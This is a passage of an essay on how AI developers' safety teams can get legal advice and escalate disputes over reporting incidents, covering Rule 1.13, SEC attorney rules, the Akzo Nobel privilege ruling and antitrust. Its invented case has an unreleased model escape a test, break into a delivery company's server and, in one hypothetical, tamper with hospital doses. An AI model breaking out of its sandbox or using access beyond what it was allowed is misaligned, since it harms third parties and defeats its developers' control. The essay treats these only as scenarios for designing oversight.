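An in-house lawyer assigned to safety would be the fastest. She could read the logs on day 0, and she would already know that the test was not designed to study concealment. On day 1 she could raise the EU guidelines with company counsel before he committed to an answer. If he had overlooked them, the dispute might end there. If the general counsel had already told the chief executive that no report was necessary, the safety lawyer would have to contradict her boss, and she would need protections like those inspectors general negotiated for their lawyers.

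A screened in-house lawyer would give a more independent opinion, provided the company set up the screen on day 0. The screen would fail if she attended the day 1 meeting where company counsel explained his view. She would work from the agreed statement of facts and write her opinion on day 3 without seeing his. The screen would also keep some information from her. For example, if the delivery company phoned the legal department on day 2 to ask about strange activity on its server, she might not hear of the call, so the company would have to add new facts to the statement as they came in.

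Outside counsel for the team might have more experience with EU law, which matters most in this case. But a firm that the team first called on day 1 might need two days to check for conflicts of interest and another day to get access to the files. The company would also have to protect those files. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests precautions for outside reviewers that would work for lawyers too, such as recording which files they open and having them read the most sensitive ones in a secure room.

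Suppose the firm advises on day 3 that the company should report the break-in to the AI Office. The safety team could show management a strong legal opinion, but the company would still decide whether to file the report. If management refused, the team could not file it in the company's name.

Outside counsel for a board committee could give the same advice to people who may be able to order a report. The committee would need the authority to do so in its charter or in a contract, because the power to stop a release doesn't clearly include the power to report a past incident. Part-time directors are also harder to reach. The committee's lawyer would probably be most useful on day 4, when management had seen the second opinion and still refused to report. She could explain the disagreement to the committee's chair in a half-hour call, leaving him a day to act.

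Personal counsel would advise an employee on what they may safely do if the company does not report the incident. The engineer who found the gap in the logs, for example, might go to the Attorney General under SB 53. The lawyer could not tell the company what to report.

An employer may also press an employee about what she told her lawyer. Hinshaw's *No Harm, No Foul* (2019) describes a San Diego police investigation into a leaked report, in which investigators questioned a detective about her conversations with the lawyer representing her in a lawsuit against the city. She invoked attorney-client privilege, but faced discipline and dismissal, and the city attorney's office obtained privileged communications. A California appeal court declined to disqualify that office because the communications were irrelevant. An engineer whose company is investigating a leak should ask her lawyer in advance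 how to answer questions about their conversations.

None of the five arrangements would guarantee that the delivery company is warned promptly. The safety team could ask its lawyer on day 1 whether anything prevents its employer from warning the delivery company, and usually very little would. Company counsel may worry that a warning will invite a lawsuit, but if the stolen password still works, someone else could use it while the lawyers argue.

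### Taking the disagreement higher

If the safety team's lawyer still thinks that the company must report, the ABA's Rule 1.13 may require her to take the matter above the general counsel. Under paragraph (b), in the Minnesota version published by the state's Revisor of Statutes, a lawyer must act if she knows that someone in the organisation is violating a legal duty to it, or breaking the law in a way that others could reasonably attribute to it, and that this is likely to cause the organisation substantial injury. She must normally refer the matter to a higher authority, and to the highest if necessary. The highest authority is ordinarily the board, although the D.C. Bar notes that the law sometimes gives the role to others, such as the independent directors.

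The lawyer in the invented case probably doesn't "know" of a violation, because the EU rules are unclear and company counsel has a defensible reading. The rule may not require her to act, but she can still go to the board. A comment in *Me. R. Prof. Cond. 1.13*, Maine's version of the rule, allows a lawyer to bring any sufficiently important matter to the organisation's highest authority when she reasonably believes this is in the organisation's best interest. A company could remove any doubt by stating in its incident policy that she can do this without the general counsel's permission.

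Paragraph (c) of the rule, as given in the Colorado Bar Association's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client*, allows a lawyer to disclose information outside the organisation only if two conditions are met. The organisation's highest authority must have insisted on a clear violation of law or failed to address it, and the lawyer must reasonably believe that the violation is reasonably certain to cause the organisation substantial injury. The organisation here is the AI developer, so harm to the Dutch delivery company would count only if it also seriously hurt the developer. Even then, a lawyer in California could not rely on paragraph (c), because the state's version of the rule does not permit such disclosure, and most AI safety lawyers could take the dispute no further than the board.

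The rule does make it harder to silence a lawyer by firing her. Paragraph (e) of the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* (2022) covers a lawyer who reasonably believes she was fired for referring a matter upwards. She must do what she reasonably believes necessary to ensure that the organization's highest authority learns of her dismissal. A general counsel who fired the safety team's lawyer on day 4 would therefore probably alert the board to the dispute.

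The US SEC's attorney conduct rules (17 CFR Part 205) set out a more detailed procedure for lawyers who practise before the SEC on behalf of companies that issue securities. A lawyer who finds credible evidence of a material violation of securities law, or of a breach of fiduciary duty, must report it to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must look into it. If the lawyer doesn't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must take it to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. She may skip the first step if she reasonably thinks it would be futile, and in some cases she may disclose the matter to the SEC without the company's consent.

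Failing to report an AI incident would not usually fall under these rules, though misleading investors about it might. The rules already apply to lawyers who practise before the SEC for Meta, a listed company, and would apply to OpenAI's lawyers once it files to sell shares to the public. An AI company could still copy the sequence for safety disputes, replacing "a reasonable time" with fixed deadlines. In the invented case, company counsel might get one day to respond and the next person another day.

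Before going to the board, the lawyer can ask for a second opinion. Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.13* and the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* both list this among the steps a lawyer may take, after asking the people involved to reconsider and before going higher. The opinion should be in writing and go to whoever has to decide. For the invented case, two pages might be enough on whether a break-in by an unreleased model is a serious cybersecurity breach, with a sentence on how confident the lawyer is.

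The company should then have someone to make the decision, named before any incident occurs. The general counsel is a poor choice if his own opinion is in dispute, and so is an executive whose bonus depends on the launch. A chief security officer or chief risk officer might be suitable, with a deputy in case of illness or travel. The company could also adopt a rule that it sends the AI Office a short first report if nobody has decided by the end of day 4. It can correct that report later because the code expects updates, and developers may also amend their reports in California.

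Reporting by default would produce some unnecessary reports. Regulators who get too many may stop reading them carefully, and the company would spend time answering questions about trivial events. These drawbacks seem acceptable for break-ins into other organisations' systems, which should be rare, but would be harder to justify for every failed test.

### Opinion shopping and delay

An AI company with several lawyers could rely on the one who says yes, as Rumsfeld did in the interrogation dispute. The SEC's rules leave some room for this. A company can respond appropriately to a lawyer's warning by having another lawyer review the evidence, with the consent of the board or a suitable committee. This can be enough if the second lawyer advises that he could properly assert a "colorable defense" for the company in an investigation. Such a defence can still lose, so a company could meet this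 test without having the better reading of the law.

The company and the safety team could prevent each other from shopping for opinions by agreeing in advance on one outside law firm that neither could replace during a dispute. Both would give the firm the same page of facts and ask it the same question, such as "What is the better reading of the code?" rather than "Can we defend not reporting?"

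Choosing the firm early would also reduce delay. The firm could check for conflicts, sign confidentiality terms and learn how the company runs its tests months before anyone needed an opinion. If one of its lawyers then spent eight hours on the invented case at $1,500 an hour, the opinion would cost $12,000. That is small compared with California's maximum penalty, although a company that asked for an opinion on every unusual test result would spend a lot more.

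Some incidents are too urgent to wait for a second opinion. If the model had entered a hospital's system and might have changed patients' doses, the company would have to call the hospital and the authorities at once. It could get the second opinion once the patients were safe.

An outside review after the event could help with less urgent problems. Homewood and colleagues discuss having an independent organisation, possibly a law firm, check whether an AI company follows its own safety framework. They note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior managers. Reviewers could read a year of decisions not to report and look for a pattern that nobody would notice in a single case. But the legal department might oversee which documents the reviewers receive, so the company should give them the complete list of incidents and let them choose which files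 to read.

### Losing privilege, and the Akzo Nobel ruling

A written second opinion could also be used against the company. If the safety team's lawyer writes that the company must report the incident and the company doesn't, a plaintiff would want to show the opinion to a jury. In the United States, privilege would normally protect the opinion but not the page of facts. Keeping the two in separate documents lets the company report the facts without disclosing the advice.

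EU law gives in-house lawyers less protection. In 2003 officials from the European Commission and the British competition authority searched the offices of Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemicals company, and its subsidiary Akcros near Manchester. They took copies of emails between Akcros's general manager and a lawyer in Akzo's legal department. Akzo claimed privilege, pointing out that the lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar and had to follow its rules on independence.

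In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employed lawyer can't be as independent as a lawyer at an outside firm, whatever his bar's rules require, because he depends on his employer economically and has close ties to it. Communications with him are therefore not privileged in the Commission's competition investigations. Communications with outside counsel are privileged if they concern the client's rights of defence and the lawyer is entitled to practise in the European Economic Area, so an opinion from a San Francisco firm with no European lawyers would not qualify.

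The ruling covers competition investigations, and it is unclear whether it also applies when the AI Office investigates a model. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so a cautious company should assume it might. If it does, an assigned or screened in-house lawyer could be the wrong person to write a frank opinion on the EU code, even if the company protected her well from the general counsel. She could still explain the test and the facts to a European law firm, which would then write the opinion.

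Companies could respond to *Akzo* by telling in-house lawyers not to write anything about Europe. That would make it much harder for a safety team to find out what the lawyers advised, and OpenAI's dispute over GPT-4 Turbo showed how badly people can disagree about advice they have only heard second-hand. A short email from company counsel stating his conclusion, followed by a privileged opinion from outside counsel, would make confusion less likely.

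The Court treated employment itself as a limit on a lawyer's independence, and safety staff who distrust their legal departments believe something similar. But the Court was deciding which documents regulators may read, and it did not find that in-house lawyers give worse advice.

### Antitrust advice about warning a rival

Suppose the company fixes the weakness that let its model escape, and the safety team learns that a rival uses the same testing software. The team wants to warn the rival, but company counsel tells it not to because sharing information with a competitor can break antitrust law.

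Here the legal risk falls mainly on the company, though serious antitrust violations can also lead to criminal charges against individuals. Company counsel therefore has a strong reason to get the answer right, so the team gains little from having its own lawyer. The team does need to know exactly what the antitrust concern is. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a technical warning about a bug doesn't ordinarily do that. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

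The advice should change if the two teams go further and agree that neither company will release a model until both have fixed the software. That agreement would limit competition between the companies, even if its purpose was safety. A lawyer would ask who proposed the delay, how long it would last and whether the companies had discussed prices or launch dates. She might suggest that each company decide for itself whether to delay, or that both ask a regulator to set the condition.

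A clear answer from counsel might be, "You may send the rival a description of the bug and the fix. Do not discuss when either company will release its next model." The team could then send the warning the same afternoon. If counsel says only that "antitrust is a problem", a second opinion is worthwhile. In Europe it should come from an outside firm, since *Akzo* was a competition case.

The safety team might prefer to send the warning through the state, but SB 53 doesn't allow California officials to pass incident reports to other developers exposed to the same failure. The Institute for Law & AI recommends letting the state send confidential alerts to those developers. The rival would then learn about the weakness without the two companies having to talk.
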